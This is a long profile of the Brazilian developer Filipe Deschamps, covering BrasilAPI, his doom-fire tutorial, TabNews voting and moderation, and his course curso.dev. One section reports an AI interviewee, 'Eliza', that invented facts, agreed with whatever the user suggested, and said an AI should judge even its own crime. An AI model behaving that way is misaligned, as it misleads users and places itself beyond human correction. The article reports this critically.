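# Filipe Deschamps: Brazilian developer, YouTuber, newsletter author and founder of TabNews

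## Who is Filipe Deschamps, and what has he built as a developer?

Filipe Deschamps is a Brazilian software developer who runs a Portuguese-language YouTube channel about programming. He also publishes a technology newsletter, which has its own account on TabNews, the discussion site he founded for people who work with software. In June 2024, his profile on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, linked to his online programming course, curso.dev. The most bookmarked project on that profile is BrasilAPI, a free service that supplies other programs with Brazilian public data such as postal codes, bank lists and holidays.

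Deschamps worked as a developer before he made videos. In January 2022 he posted *Transcript do que o Guilherme Silveira trocou de informação com a GTP-3*, an interview that Guilherme Silveira, a developer turned technology teacher, had conducted with the help of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The introduction describes Deschamps as a software developer who became a YouTuber and who worked in Brazil before moving to Canada. In the answers under his name, he prefers the programming language JavaScript after working a lot in PHP, an older language common on web servers, and he seems to be working full time on his channel. GPT-3 may have generated some of these answers, and the transcript does not mark which, so they are weak evidence. Neither the transcript nor his GitHub profile shows who employed him, how he learned to program or when he began to live from his own projects.

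One of Deschamps's older libraries, or ready-made components that developers build into their own software, is cep-promise, which looks up Brazilian postal codes. The security company Snyk's listing, *cep-promise*, dates version 1.0.3 to September 2016. The library later became part of BrasilAPI.

### Open source, repositories, stars and APIs

Deschamps publishes these projects as open source software, so anyone may read the code, propose changes to it and reuse it under the terms of its licence. BrasilAPI has the MIT licence, one of the most permissive. It allows companies to use the code in commercial products and mainly requires them to keep the copyright and licence notice.

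The code of such a project is kept in a repository, an online folder that also records every change. Developers call each recorded change a commit, and the list of commits shows who changed what and when. GitHub lets people who have never met work on the same program. Anyone can copy a public repository into their own account, edit this copy, called a fork, and propose the changes to the original project's maintainers, who accept or reject them.

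GitHub users can also star a repository, which bookmarks it publicly. Developers often use the number of stars to judge popularity, but it is a rough measure because people can star software with one click without running it. A developer with a video audience can therefore collect stars from viewers who never use the software. Download counts are closer to actual use, though automated systems may inflate them by downloading the same library again each time they rebuild a program.

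An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or services from another. A person can look up the street for a postal code on a website, but a program has trouble reading a page laid out for people. An API gives the program the street, city and state as separate values, under the same labels every time. Online shops use this at checkout to fill in the street and city as soon as a customer types the postal code.

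### BrasilAPI

Many separate bodies hold Brazil's public data. The central bank publishes the list of institutions that take part in PIX, the national instant payment system. The statistics institute, IBGE, has data on municipalities, the research foundation FIPE compiles vehicle prices, and the forecasting centre CPTEC covers the weather. A developer who needs all four must learn four formats and maintain four connections.

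Postal codes are a harder case. Correios, the state postal company, does not open its postal-code data, so businesses must either request addresses one at a time through its API or buy the whole database, according to the notes to a similar lookup library on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open source software. The same notes describe the API as notorious for outages, which disrupt online shops and any other system that has to turn a code into an address.

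BrasilAPI puts these sources behind one interface. Its slogan is a question, "Vamos transformar o Brasil em uma API?", or "Shall we turn Brazil into an API?" The feature list of one library for the service, on the package registry Hex, runs to fifteen kinds of data, among them banks, brokerage firms, companies, weather, vehicle prices and the codes that classify traded goods. That library is for the programming language Elixir, and its documentation on HexDocs includes these examples:

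| Kind of data | What a program sends | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | A 14-digit registration number | Legal name, trade name, city, status, line of business, capital |
| Telephone area codes | 11 | The state of São Paulo and a list of cities |
| National holidays | 2021 | The date and name of each holiday |
| Exchange rates | US dollar, 13 February 2025 | A buying rate of 5.7624 reais and a selling rate of 5.763 |
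| Books | An ISBN, the number on the back cover | Title, authors, publisher, number of pages |
| Internet domains | A name ending in .br | Whether the name is free, with alternative endings |

The exchange rate series begins on 28 November 1984, and a request for a weekend or holiday returns the rate for the last business day.

A shop's program might, for example, use BrasilAPI to look up the address for the postal code 89010025. The Elixir library accepts the code with or without its hyphen and checks only that it has eight digits; an entry such as "123" produces an error message. BrasilAPI then queries several outside providers, including Correios and the postal-code service ViaCEP. It returns the street (Rua Doutor Luiz de Freitas Melro), neighbourhood (Centro), city (Blumenau) and state (SC, for Santa Catarina), along with a "service" field that names the provider that supplied the address,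 in this case ViaCEP.

If Correios is down at that moment, BrasilAPI can still get the address from another provider. The shop's program receives the same fields as usual and needs no extra code to handle the failure. If no provider can match a postal code, such as 00000000, BrasilAPI returns error 404, which means "not found". In case BrasilAPI itself goes down, the Elixir library by default waits up to 30 seconds for a reply and retries a failed request up to three times.

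The lookup has two versions. The newer one adds geographic coordinates, according to HexDocs' *Brasilapi.Cep.API*, and is the Elixir library's default. In the Blumenau example the coordinates field is empty, so programs cannot rely on the lookup for a map position.

This kind of fallback works only when several services have the same information. For books, BrasilAPI can query four catalogues and return the fastest response. The list of PIX participants, however, comes from a file that the central bank publishes, and when the bank changed the file's format, a volunteer had to adapt BrasilAPI's code. Much of the work on such a service is this kind of maintenance, which continues after the first version is online.

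#### Who built it

BrasilAPI was running under Deschamps's name by November 2020 at the latest, though the evidence for when it began is indirect. Ecosyste.ms' *BrasilAPI* records a repository of that name in his personal GitHub account, created on 15 November 2020 and last changed two minutes later. The repository contains no software, but a short note invites visitors to watch a video explaining what happened to BrasilAPI. The video's title translates as "Why I Became a Problem for My Open Source Projects". The working code is in BrasilAPI's own GitHub organisation, a type of account that several people can administer together.

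Deschamps probably started the project in his own account, came to see his personal control as an obstacle, and moved the code to a shared account, leaving the note for anyone who followed an old link. By October 2024, 218 users had starred the empty repository, which shows how little a star can mean.

The postal-code library also appears to have moved from his account to the BrasilAPI organisation. A copy in another user's account, GitHub's *Dpbm/cep-promise*, is still labelled "forked from filipedeschamps/cep-promise", which places the original under his name. By May 2026, DepScope's *cep-promise*, a page in a directory of software packages, listed the library under the BrasilAPI organisation. BrasilAPI depends on this library for its postal codes, so code from his account remains in the service even where he no longer does the daily work.

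Other people now do that work. RepoPilot's *BrasilAPI/BrasilAPI* (2026), an automated analysis from May 2026, counted at least 27 active contributors. Eight people, not including Deschamps, had made the ten latest commits. The user alanmareines added data on investment funds, LorhanSohaky added the codes of securities on the São Paulo stock exchange, enieber extended the weather data, and BrzGab added the day of the week to the holiday list. Deschamps is still a member of the organisation and displays the project on his profile. Ten commits are a small sample and don't record advice or decisions made outside the code, but they show that the project is progressing without his programming.

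#### How widely developers use it

BrasilAPI had about 10,500 stars and 719 forks on GitHub in May 2026. Good First Issue's *BrasilAPI/BrasilAPI*, a listing for new open-source contributors, showed 7,651 stars and 562 forks on or soon after 24 March 2024. The number of stars therefore grew by roughly 37 percent in about two years. The project was already more than three years old at the earlier count, so it was still attracting interest years after its launch.

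Libraries by other developers are better evidence of use, because someone thought BrasilAPI was useful enough to write code for it. Besides the Elixir library, there is one for Rust, listed on Docs.rs as *brasilapi 0.5.2*. For R, a language popular with statisticians, *BrazilDataAPI* has functions that fetch data on banks, addresses, companies, interest rates and vehicle brands. Its manual on R-universe (2025) lists BrasilAPI as a source alongside international ones such as the World Bank. Researchers can use the package to load official Brazilian figures directly into an analysis.

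Two more libraries treat BrasilAPI as one postal-code provider among several. The JavaScript library described in Pkg Stats' *cepx* sends the same request to BrasilAPI, ViaCEP and Widenet and keeps the first reply. A PHP library, which had 8,388 installations by early December 2026 according to Packagist's *cep-php* (2026), has six possible providers, including BrasilAPI, Correios and ViaCEP. BrasilAPI itself uses Correios and ViaCEP in the same way, so the six providers offer somewhat less protection than their number suggests, because a failure at both could weaken three of them at once.

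Snyk reported that cep-promise averaged 26,249 downloads a week in January 2025, and DepScope reported 21,582 in May 2026. The two services may count differently, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that downloads declined. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *npmjs.org "apicep" keyword* reported 315 repositories and 21 published packages that depend on the library. Developers can install cep-promise without ever contacting BrasilAPI, so these numbers don't measure use of that service. They do show that other people's software relies on code that began in Deschamps's account, which stars alone could not establish.

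### rss-feed-emitter

A smaller library, rss-feed-emitter, follows RSS feeds, which are lists of the latest items that many news sites and blogs publish in a format programs can read. It repeatedly checks any number of feeds for new items and passes each one to the developer's own code, which might post it in a chat room or store it in a database. The name comes from JavaScript, where an "emitter" is a component that triggers other code when something happens.

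The library runs on Node.js, which lets developers use JavaScript outside the web browser. Its description advertises ES6, the 2015 edition of the language, which hints at the project's age. Good First Issue counted 1,147 stars and 79 forks, about a ninth of BrasilAPI's figures, and dated the latest commit to 5 June 2026, so somebody still maintains it. The same listing includes less popular tools from his account. One converts Google Docs files into formats that other programs can process and had 172 stars. Another restarts frozen screen captures in the recording program OBS on Apple computers and had two stars.

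## What does his YouTube channel teach, and how did it grow?

Deschamps often teaches programming on his YouTube channel through small projects that viewers can build. He publishes the code on GitHub, so viewers can compare it with their own. His GitHub profile, filipedeschamps, displays three of these projects: a fire effect from the video game DOOM, a set of programs that makes videos automatically, and a simple multiplayer game. He also posts interviews on the channel, including a conversation with an AI.

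Deschamps became famous when he programmed the fire effect, according to the short biography that opens the GPT-3 interview he posted in January 2022. His code was probably public by 3 March 2019, when another developer created a repository for a Python version. That developer credits Deschamps's code as the source in the version's notes, which appear in Ecosyste.ms' *Pygame doom fire*, but could have added the credit as late as August 2020. In September 2022 a learner was still building the fire along with Deschamps's tutorial, according to Ecosyste.ms' *domm-fire-deschamps*.

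By November 2025 the channel had probably passed 100,000 subscribers, and the true number may be far higher. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-brazilian-youtubers*, a copy of a curated list of Brazilian technology channels, then had him under general programming, with badges for a verified channel and weekly videos. YouTube normally accepts verification applications only from channels with at least 100,000 subscribers. The same category includes Curso em Vídeo, Código Fonte TV and Fabio Akita. The list contains a curator's recommendations and doesn't measure how many developers watch each channel.

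In the January 2022 interview, Deschamps describes how recording, editing and writing scripts take time away from programming. Two of the answers change course halfway, which suggests that GPT-3 wrote the first half and Deschamps corrected it in the second. One begins with praise for the code editor Atom, but then Deschamps says he "actually" prefers Visual Studio Code, along with DaVinci for video. The other first gives good audio as the hardest part of editing, then changes this to fine-tuning the last 10 percent.

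### doom-fire-algorithm

DOOM is a shooting game from 1993, and its PlayStation version had flames on the title screen. In *Doom Fire in PICO-8*, Richardson describes rebuilding these flames for PICO-8, a program that imitates a very limited old games console. He credits a guide by the programmer Fabien Sanglard, as do several other people who have rebuilt the effect. Deschamps turned the existing effect into a project for learners. On GitHub, he calls it a "really simple algorithm" and welcomes all experiments.

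An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and this one needs no pictures of fire and no physics:

1. The program creates a grid of cells and gives each cell a number for its heat, starting at zero.
2. It sets every cell in the bottom row to the highest value. This row is the source of the fire.
3. Every other cell takes the heat of the cell below it, minus a small random loss. Heat never falls below zero.
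4. The program looks up a colour for each number and draws the grid on the screen.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times a second, with new random losses each time.

The number of colours sets the range of heat values. A C++ version of the effect hosted by Pigweed, a Google software project, has 36 colours, so heat can run from 0 to 35. Suppose that each cell loses 0, 1 or 2 units at random. One pass through a grid four cells wide, working upward from the source, might give these values:

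| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third above the source | 32 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| Second above the source | 32 | 34 | 33 | 32 |
| First above the source | 34 | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Source | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

In column 2, the first cell above the source loses nothing and stays at 35. The next loses 1 and has 34, and the one above that loses 2 and has 32. On the next pass the losses will be different, so the column's values will change slightly, which makes the flames flicker.

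The heat losses also determine the height of the fire. If losses of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the heat drops by an average of 1 unit per row, and a column of flame burns out about 35 rows above the source. A column that lost 2 units at every row would burn out after 18. The top of the fire is ragged because each column loses heat differently. A weaker source makes shorter flames. If the bottom row has a heat of 10, the fire will be about 10 rows high.

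Each heat value has a colour in a fixed list. In Pigweed's version, heat 0 is nearly black (red, green and blue are all 7 out of 255), heat 4 is dark red (87, 23, 7) and heat 9 is a rusty red (175, 63, 7). Higher values pass through orange and yellow towards white, so the fire is brightest at its base.

So far each column burns straight up. To make the flames lean and curl, a program can also move heat sideways at random as it rises. In termfun's *fire*, a version that runs in a text window, each cell sends its heat to a random spot near the one directly above. Two cells may send heat to the same spot while a neighbouring spot receives none. According to its notes, these collisions and holes hold the tongues of flame together.

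The arithmetic is easy, but there is a lot of it. Pigweed's version redraws a 320-by-240-pixel screen 27 times a second. If the fire fills that screen, with one cell per pixel, the program has to update about two million cells a second. Richardson's early attempts ran very slowly on PICO-8, so he had to reduce the height of the fire and the number of colours.

For a beginner, the project combines basic ideas such as lists of numbers, loops and random values, and any mistake shows up on the screen immediately. Deschamps's repository also became a collection of versions by other people. The awesome.facts.dev directory entry *doom-fire-algorithm* describes it as a place to recreate the effect in various programming languages and drawing tools. One contributor, edusporto, added keyboard controls to a C++ version, *doom-fire-algorithm-cpp*. The arrow keys make the fire's source stronger or weaker,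 and the space bar switches it between minimum and maximum. Another key prints the heat value of every cell, so a learner can compare the numbers with the flames.

### video-maker and the multiplayer game

The project video-maker produces a short video from a topic, with little human work. The main functions in kandi's *video-maker*, an automated summary of the code, cover text, images, rendering and uploading. Another developer built a similar tool and credited Deschamps as the inspiration. The notes to it, *This project is a tool for automatic video creation*, name the outside services that it relies on. Together, the two descriptions give this sequence:

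1. **Text.** The user enters a search term, and the program fetches the matching Wikipedia article. It removes formatting marks, which would look wrong on screen.
2. **Keywords.** IBM's Watson, a language-analysis service, picks out the important words in the text.
3. **Images.** The program searches Google for pictures that match each sentence and downloads them. It also turns the sentence itself into an image, so that viewers can read it.
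4. **Video.** The program combines the pictures and sentences into a video file.
5. **Upload.** The program asks the user for permission to use their YouTube account, through a standard called OAuth that keeps the password private, and then uploads the file.

For the term "Santos-Dumont", the program might take a sentence about the Brazilian aviator's first flight in Paris. Watson might return "Santos-Dumont" and "Paris" as keywords, which the image search would use to find pictures. The program does not understand the finished video, so an ambiguous keyword can easily bring up the wrong picture.

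Dividing the work this way lets a developer replace one part and keep the rest. For example, *AskReddit video bot* makes videos using text from popular discussions on the website Reddit instead of Wikipedia, and adds a computer-generated voice. Its installation instructions include downloading Deschamps's video-maker, so its developer probably started from his code. A weakness of the design is that the tool modelled on video-maker needs access keys from three companies, and a change at any of them could stop it from working.

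The multiplayer game is simpler. Deschamps made it to try out Socket.io, a JavaScript library that keeps a connection open between a browser and a server, so each player's moves can reach the others immediately.

### The conversation with Eliza

In another video, Deschamps interviewed an AI that gave its name as Eliza, also the name of a well-known 1960s chatbot. He published the transcript in English, and viewers commented in Portuguese. One praised his use of Synthesia, a service that turns text into a video of a talking person. A separate program therefore probably wrote the answers.

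The conversation probably dates from around 2021. One viewer suggested that Eliza was a successor to Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, and said Microsoft had had five years to improve it. Another noted that the video was older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

The model may have been GPT-3, which was available at the time, but the conversation is weak evidence for this. Eliza first refused to name the company that stored its memory, then answered yes when Deschamps suggested Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI ran its models on Azure, but language models of that period often agreed with whatever the user suggested.

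Many of Eliza's answers were plainly invented. It described being sad after more than a week without an internet connection. It also claimed that 95 percent of Deschamps's viewers liked his channel and 3 percent disliked it, mainly because his age prevented them from subscribing. Eliza recalled his name, but he had given it earlier in the conversation, and such models can reuse any earlier text.

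Deschamps pressed for examples when the answers were vague. When he asked what crimes an AI could commit, Eliza first answered crimes "in the digital environment", and after another question added that it could fake something on the internet. It also said that an AI should act as judge even in a case about its own crime. Deschamps said he disagreed.

His last question was whether AIs would replace programmers. The model, Eliza, answered yes, saying that AIs could write more and better programs than most programmers, and nobody would need to pay them. He ended the conversation without responding to that answer.

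The comments were divided. Many viewers found the video sensational or frightening. One compared programmers to the shoemakers of the Industrial Revolution, many of whom suffered but had to adapt. Others expected companies to replace their workers and cause a social collapse, and one predicted that AI would take 95 percent of the world's jobs. Another viewer saw no problem in that, because goods and services could then be free for everyone. Another thought AI could write pieces of code but doubted that it could build a complete system without help, and thought any collapse was a long way off.

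Deschamps spoke more hopefully about automation in the January 2022 interview. His favourite thing about programming was that one person or a small team could use it to have a huge impact. This answer is probably his own, because it begins by objecting that the question is unrelated to the previous one. He advised young people who want to work in technology to be careful about the natural fear that comes with learning something new. He did not predict in the interview what would happen to programmers' jobs.

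### Copies and credits from other developers

Viewers appear to have used his teaching projects differently from his other software. In May 2026, they had far more forks for each star:

| Project | Purpose | Stars | Forks | Forks per 100 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplayer game | Teaching | 1,300 | 618 | 48 |
| video-maker | Teaching | 2,500 | 603 | 24 |
| doom-fire-algorithm | Teaching | 1,400 | 290 | 21 |
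| rss-feed-emitter | Ready-made component | 1,100 | 79 | 7 |
| BrasilAPI | Public service | 10,500 | 719 | 7 |

This is probably because people copy a teaching project to work on it themselves, while developers can use BrasilAPI or rss-feed-emitter without copying the code. Forks are still an imperfect measure of learning, since some people fork a project and never open it again, and others follow a tutorial without forking it. Anyone who wants to add a version to doom-fire-algorithm also normally has to fork it first, which raises its fork count.

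The developer who made the Wikipedia video tool calls him "the master Filipe Deschamps". Another developer, const-void, used the effect from Deschamps's fire project in *DOOM-fire-zig* to test terminals, the text windows in which developers type commands, and credited both Deschamps and Sanglard. A full screen of changing colours forces a terminal to process a lot of text for every frame. In these tests, the terminal kitty handled the fire very well, while Apple's Terminal performed poorly and seemed to drop frames.

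## How do his newsletter, TabNews and curso.dev work?

Readers of Deschamps's newsletter discuss its stories on his site TabNews. Students of his course, curso.dev, learn to program by building their own version of TabNews. Many of the first users of all three were probably viewers of his YouTube channel.

### The newsletter

The newsletter passes on technology news from other outlets. Its editors reply to readers on TabNews through the account NewsletterOficial. When a reader called uriel asked about phone calls, they replied that the answer depended on the type of call, such as ordinary calls, telemarketing or scams, and that the original article did not have this information. The editors therefore seem to summarise published articles and go back to them when readers want to know more.

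The editors also correct mistakes that readers report. A reader called ikidon told them about a wrong link, probably in the spring of 2024. They thanked ikidon and replaced the link with one to an article on the security news site BleepingComputer about a new Chrome feature that protects login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. A thief who copies one of these files may be able to enter the account without the password. The editors could correct the link on TabNews, but not in emails already sent.

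In some replies, the editors explain a story's background. One reader, TheSirion, asked about a startup that deals in zero-days, which are security flaws still unknown to a program's maker. The editors explained that the startup offers ways to exploit these flaws to agencies such as the FBI, which can use them to track criminals. Specialists who discover the flaws may supply them to the startup. On other stories, readers shared their own material and the editors thanked them.

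In the reply about the link, the editors wrote that "we" had changed it, which may mean that several people produce the newsletter, though one person could also write this way. Another reply probably dates from 2022 or early 2023, so the newsletter was running by then.

### TabNews

TabNews is a forum where users write the posts and vote on which ones deserve attention. Another developer had written an unofficial Android app for it by about May 2022, so the site was open by then.

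GabrielSozinho, a user who helped moderate TabNews around 2022 and contributed to its code, gave the date of the app. He also explained many of the site's rules to newcomers in his comments. These comments date from TabNews's first year or so, and some rules may have changed since.

#### Publishing a post

TabNews users write posts in Markdown, which formats text with ordinary punctuation marks. Around 2022, they had to store pictures on another website and link to them. When one user wanted to add a screenshot, GabrielSozinho linked them to a guide on where to store it.

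A TabNews post must be about technology or programming and have "concrete value" for its readers. Moderators interpret the subject fairly broadly. GabrielSozinho told one user that a post about health would be welcome if it had a technological context. He also defended a post about social networks and short videos, although he doubted most users would be interested in it. People who want a forum on other subjects can copy the site's open source code and start one.

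TabNews is in Portuguese. Around 2022, GabrielSozinho advised someone who had posted in another language to translate the text or delete it, since users would probably vote it down. In another case, a moderator removed a post in English, referred its author to the site's guide to good content and warned that repeated violations could lead to a ban. The public removal notice included the original text.

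#### Votes and TabCoins

Readers rate posts and comments by adding or removing points called TabCoins. GabrielSozinho noted that a total could fall below zero. The lowest-rated post he knew of invited people to learn plain JavaScript and declared "enough of" React.js, a popular tool for building web pages.

Readers could also vote more than once on the same post. GabrielSozinho liked one article so much that he clicked the TabCoins button six times. Suppose that a post starts with 1 TabCoin and each vote adds or removes 1:

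| Event | Change | Post's total |
|---|---|---|
| The author publishes the post | +1 | 1 |
| Four readers each vote for it once | +4 | 5 |
| One enthusiastic reader votes for it six times | +6 | 11 |
| Three readers each vote against it once | −3 | 8 |

In this example, one enthusiastic reader has more influence than the four others who liked the post. Without that reader, the post would have 2 TabCoins instead of 8, so the total reflects how strongly people feel as well as how many voted.

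TabNews limits this power by giving each user a balance of TabCoins. GabrielSozinho linked being able to vote many times to the TabCoins a user earns from valuable posts, which suggests that voting costs TabCoins. His TabNews profile at one point showed 56 TabCoins and 1,555 units of a separate currency called TabCash. If a vote cost two TabCoins, for example, 56 would pay for 28 votes. A new user would have to write something others liked before voting very often.

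The site also lists recent posts, where readers can find a new post before it has any votes. This is important for unknown authors, whose posts would otherwise need votes before readers could see them.

#### Moderation

Users usually deal with weak posts by voting, but moderators can remove posts that break the terms of use. GabrielSozinho removed a post under the fifth rule, which prohibits posts with an exclusively commercial purpose, such as those that only tell people to buy a product. A developer can probably still present a product if the post also teaches readers something, such as how the developer built it.

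The same rule prohibits hidden tracking, such as tracking pixels. These are tiny, invisible images that a browser fetches from someone else's server, which can then record the visit. On a site where authors link to pictures stored elsewhere, any of those pictures could be used to record visits.

Under the first rule, users should be both "brutally exact" and empathetic, so they may say plainly that a post is wrong but must consider the person who wrote it. GabrielSozinho asked one user to delete a comment that he thought broke this rule. Around the same time, another user, obrunoanastacio, wanted the rules to prohibit discrimination explicitly and to cover spam and unauthorised advertising.

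The severest penalty is what moderators call a "nuke". A user who receives it can no longer log in, vote or publish.

Deleting a post also seems to take back the TabCoins it earned its author. Around 2022, GabrielSozinho deleted posts from accounts called robot, mrx and ryzen, which he suspected one person had created to test the site, and the accounts' balances became negative. If an account earned 5 TabCoins from its posts and spent 4 on votes, deleting those posts would leave it at −4, and it would have to earn more before it could vote again. This makes it harder to benefit from fake accounts that publish worthless posts and vote for one another.

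GabrielSozinho responded fairly mildly, pointing out to the tester that TabNews has a separate test version where people can try such things without disturbing anyone.

#### Sponsored posts

TabNews bans purely commercial posts but still carries advertising. Pages on the site load a "sponsored post" below the discussion, as on *[ChatGPT] Me ajudem a entender* ("Help me understand"). The label lets readers distinguish sponsored posts from ordinary ones.

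Deschamps has also had income from paying members of his YouTube channel. Around 2022, GabrielSozinho explained to a user how to become one. The memberships and sponsored posts don't show how much TabNews costs to run or who pays for it.

#### How users change the site

Users can propose changes to the site's code as well as write posts for it. GabrielSozinho repeatedly asked people to put their suggestions in the GitHub repository, because too many of them were publishing the same ideas as posts. His instructions and those of other contributors give roughly this procedure:

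1. The user checks whether someone has already suggested the change. If not, they open an "issue", a public discussion page for one problem or idea.
2. They copy the code and start their own version of the site. GabrielSozinho did this in GitHub Codespaces, a service that runs the project on a remote computer, and needed only two commands.
3. They run the project's automated tests before changing anything. If a test fails later, they then know that their own change probably caused it.
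4. They write the change and propose it to the maintainers.
5. Other people can try it in a preview version of the site. This version has separate accounts, so testers have to register again.

Contributing can be difficult for a beginner. In *Oh meu Deus, os testes não passaram (ajuda)*, or "Oh my God, the tests didn't pass (help)", a newcomer described trying to contribute on a teacher's recommendation. The project started without problems but failed its tests before they had changed a line. They didn't know where to ask for help, so they asked on TabNews itself.

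Deschamps does not maintain the site alone. Besides GabrielSozinho, a developer called aprendendofelipe displayed the TabNews repository on his GitHub profile in June 2024, next to two tools for cleaning up text. One removes unsafe elements from web content, and the other strips out Markdown. A forum needs such tools because users could otherwise hide harmful code in their posts. Aprendendofelipe was therefore probably a contributor, though his profile doesn't list his role.

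Some developers have built unofficial projects around TabNews. In June 2024, GitHub had 37 public repositories labelled "tabnews", including apps, a bot for the chat service Discord and a script that adds a search bar to the site. One developer made a personal blog that displays his TabNews posts, and GabrielSozinho made a statistics site called TabStats. Such projects can easily fall out of use. For example, the unofficial Android app had an error from the day it appeared in Google's app store, and its developer had stopped updating the code.

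#### Size and activity

The best available figures come from *What is Tabnews*, undated notes in English that appear to come from a lesson on curso.dev. Three months after the official launch, they say, 500,000 people were already visiting the site and had viewed its content 3 million times. The notes also give these totals, which may be from the same time or somewhat later:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
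| Registered users | 27,000 |
| Posts | 8,200 |
| Replies and other interactions | 34,000 |
| Contributors to the code | 50 |
| GitHub stars | 3,000 |

TabNews had about four replies for every post, so people used it for discussion as well as for publishing their own work. If the figures are from the same time, it had about 18 visitors for each registered user, though visitor counts of this kind are usually too high because someone who uses both a phone and a laptop may count twice. Most people probably came to read, many of them through Google, which sent almost 60,000 clicks in 30 days, up from about 36,000 in the previous period.

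Elsewhere, the notes list 180,000 visitors, 900,000 views and 80,000 publications, without a time period. The number of publications is almost ten times the 8,200 posts in the table. It may be a later count or include comments.

The repository had 4,852 stars and 359 forks around April 2024, according to the listing *filipedeschamps repositories*. By May 2026, it had about 6,300 stars and 498 forks, according to the profile filipedeschamps, increases of roughly 30 and 39 percent.

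#### Complaints about quality

Authors do not always like how the community votes. Around 2023, TallysonRuanNeves told another user that everyone on TabNews had had their posts downvoted. He saw this as part of the aim of being as good as possible. His answer is reasonable if voters judge a post's quality, but less so if they punish unpopular opinions. The low score of the "enough of React.js" post could reflect either.

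After ChatGPT came out, some users began posting their conversations with it. *Me ajudem a entender* showed an understanding of the technology but asked what concrete value these transcripts had, since anyone could have such a conversation. One user replied that ChatGPT helped at work with emails, contracts and repetitive tasks in Excel. That was a good reason to use ChatGPT, but it did not explain why anyone should publish the transcripts. Under the site's general standard, a transcript would need to teach readers something they could not easily get by asking the same question.

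### curso.dev

Deschamps linked to curso.dev on his GitHub profile with the question "Do you want to feel competent at programming?" The course had probably begun by the end of July 2023, when a student created a repository for it.

Students rebuild TabNews from an empty folder. According to *What is Tabnews*, they do this because it is a real project with real users, and about 30,000 lines of code took it "from zero to production", meaning to the version that the public uses. Many beginner exercises stop when a program works on the student's own computer, but a site like TabNews also has to store other people's data, survive mistakes and keep running while its developers change it.

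#### What students practise

Students' projects contain several things that a professional team would expect to find:

- **Automated tests.** A test is a small program that checks another program. For example, it might register a user called "maria" twice and confirm that the site refuses the second attempt. One student's instructions, *This is a TabNews clone we are coding on curso.dev*, have a command that runs all the tests once and another that runs them every time the student saves a file.
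- **A database.** The projects store their data in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. Students change its structure through "migrations", small files that each describe one change. If one migration creates a table of users and a later one adds a column for email addresses, any copy of the site can apply both in the same order and end up with the same database.
- **A reproducible setup.** Programs often fail on a second computer because it has different versions of the same tools. coderCadu, in *Hackclub (Project based on Tabnews)*, names exact versions of the tools that run JavaScript and of PostgreSQL. The database runs in Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs.
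- **Deployment.** Students put their site online, often at their own web address. Some use continuous integration, in which a service checks every change automatically before it reaches the public site.

The order in which students learn these things also seems to matter. In *inicio do super portfolio*, a TabNews thread about a personal website, a commenter says the course taught them to start everything "from the base". For this student, the base meant tests, checking that the server starts properly, and causing errors on purpose to understand them. Beginners more often start with the pages that visitors see and discover problems with the server or the data much later.

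#### What students have built

Several students have published their work on GitHub. The directory Ecosyste.ms records when they created each project and when they last changed it:

| Student | First and last recorded activity | Features | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| evans-costa | July 2023 to August 2025 | Docker, PostgreSQL, migrations, own web address | Ecosyste.ms, December 2025 |
| vitorhonna | November to December 2023 | Own web address | Ecosyste.ms, January 2025 |
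| andrerousselet | January to June 2024 | Online through the hosting service Vercel | Ecosyste.ms, January 2025 |
| vickttor | May to August 2024 | Next.js and React for the web pages, own web address | Ecosyste.ms, August 2024 |
| andradeleo | November 2024 to August 2025 | Tests, continuous integration, own web address | Ecosyste.ms, August 2025 |

The recorded work lasted from 27 days to just over two years. The last two students may have continued for longer, since Ecosyste.ms checked their projects within hours of the latest change. The other three projects had gone at least four months without a change, but those students may have finished, given up or moved the work elsewhere.

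These students are also unlikely to be typical. Someone who leaves after the first lesson may never publish anything, so public repositories give too favourable a picture. They are good evidence that some students got far enough to set up a database, write tests or put a site online, but they do not measure how many finish the course or find work as programmers.

TabNews's public code makes students' projects harder to judge. A student who is stuck can learn from a working solution, but an employer can't tell from a finished copy how much the student worked out alone.

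Projects that depart from the original are more informative in this respect, because the student has to make some decisions that Deschamps didn't make. FilipiRafael turned the course project into a news site for digital nomads, people who work online while travelling. coderCadu's unfinished Hackclub is a place for hackers to write about their experiences and discuss ideas. Another student is adapting TabNews for Brazilian users of Godot, a free program for making video games.
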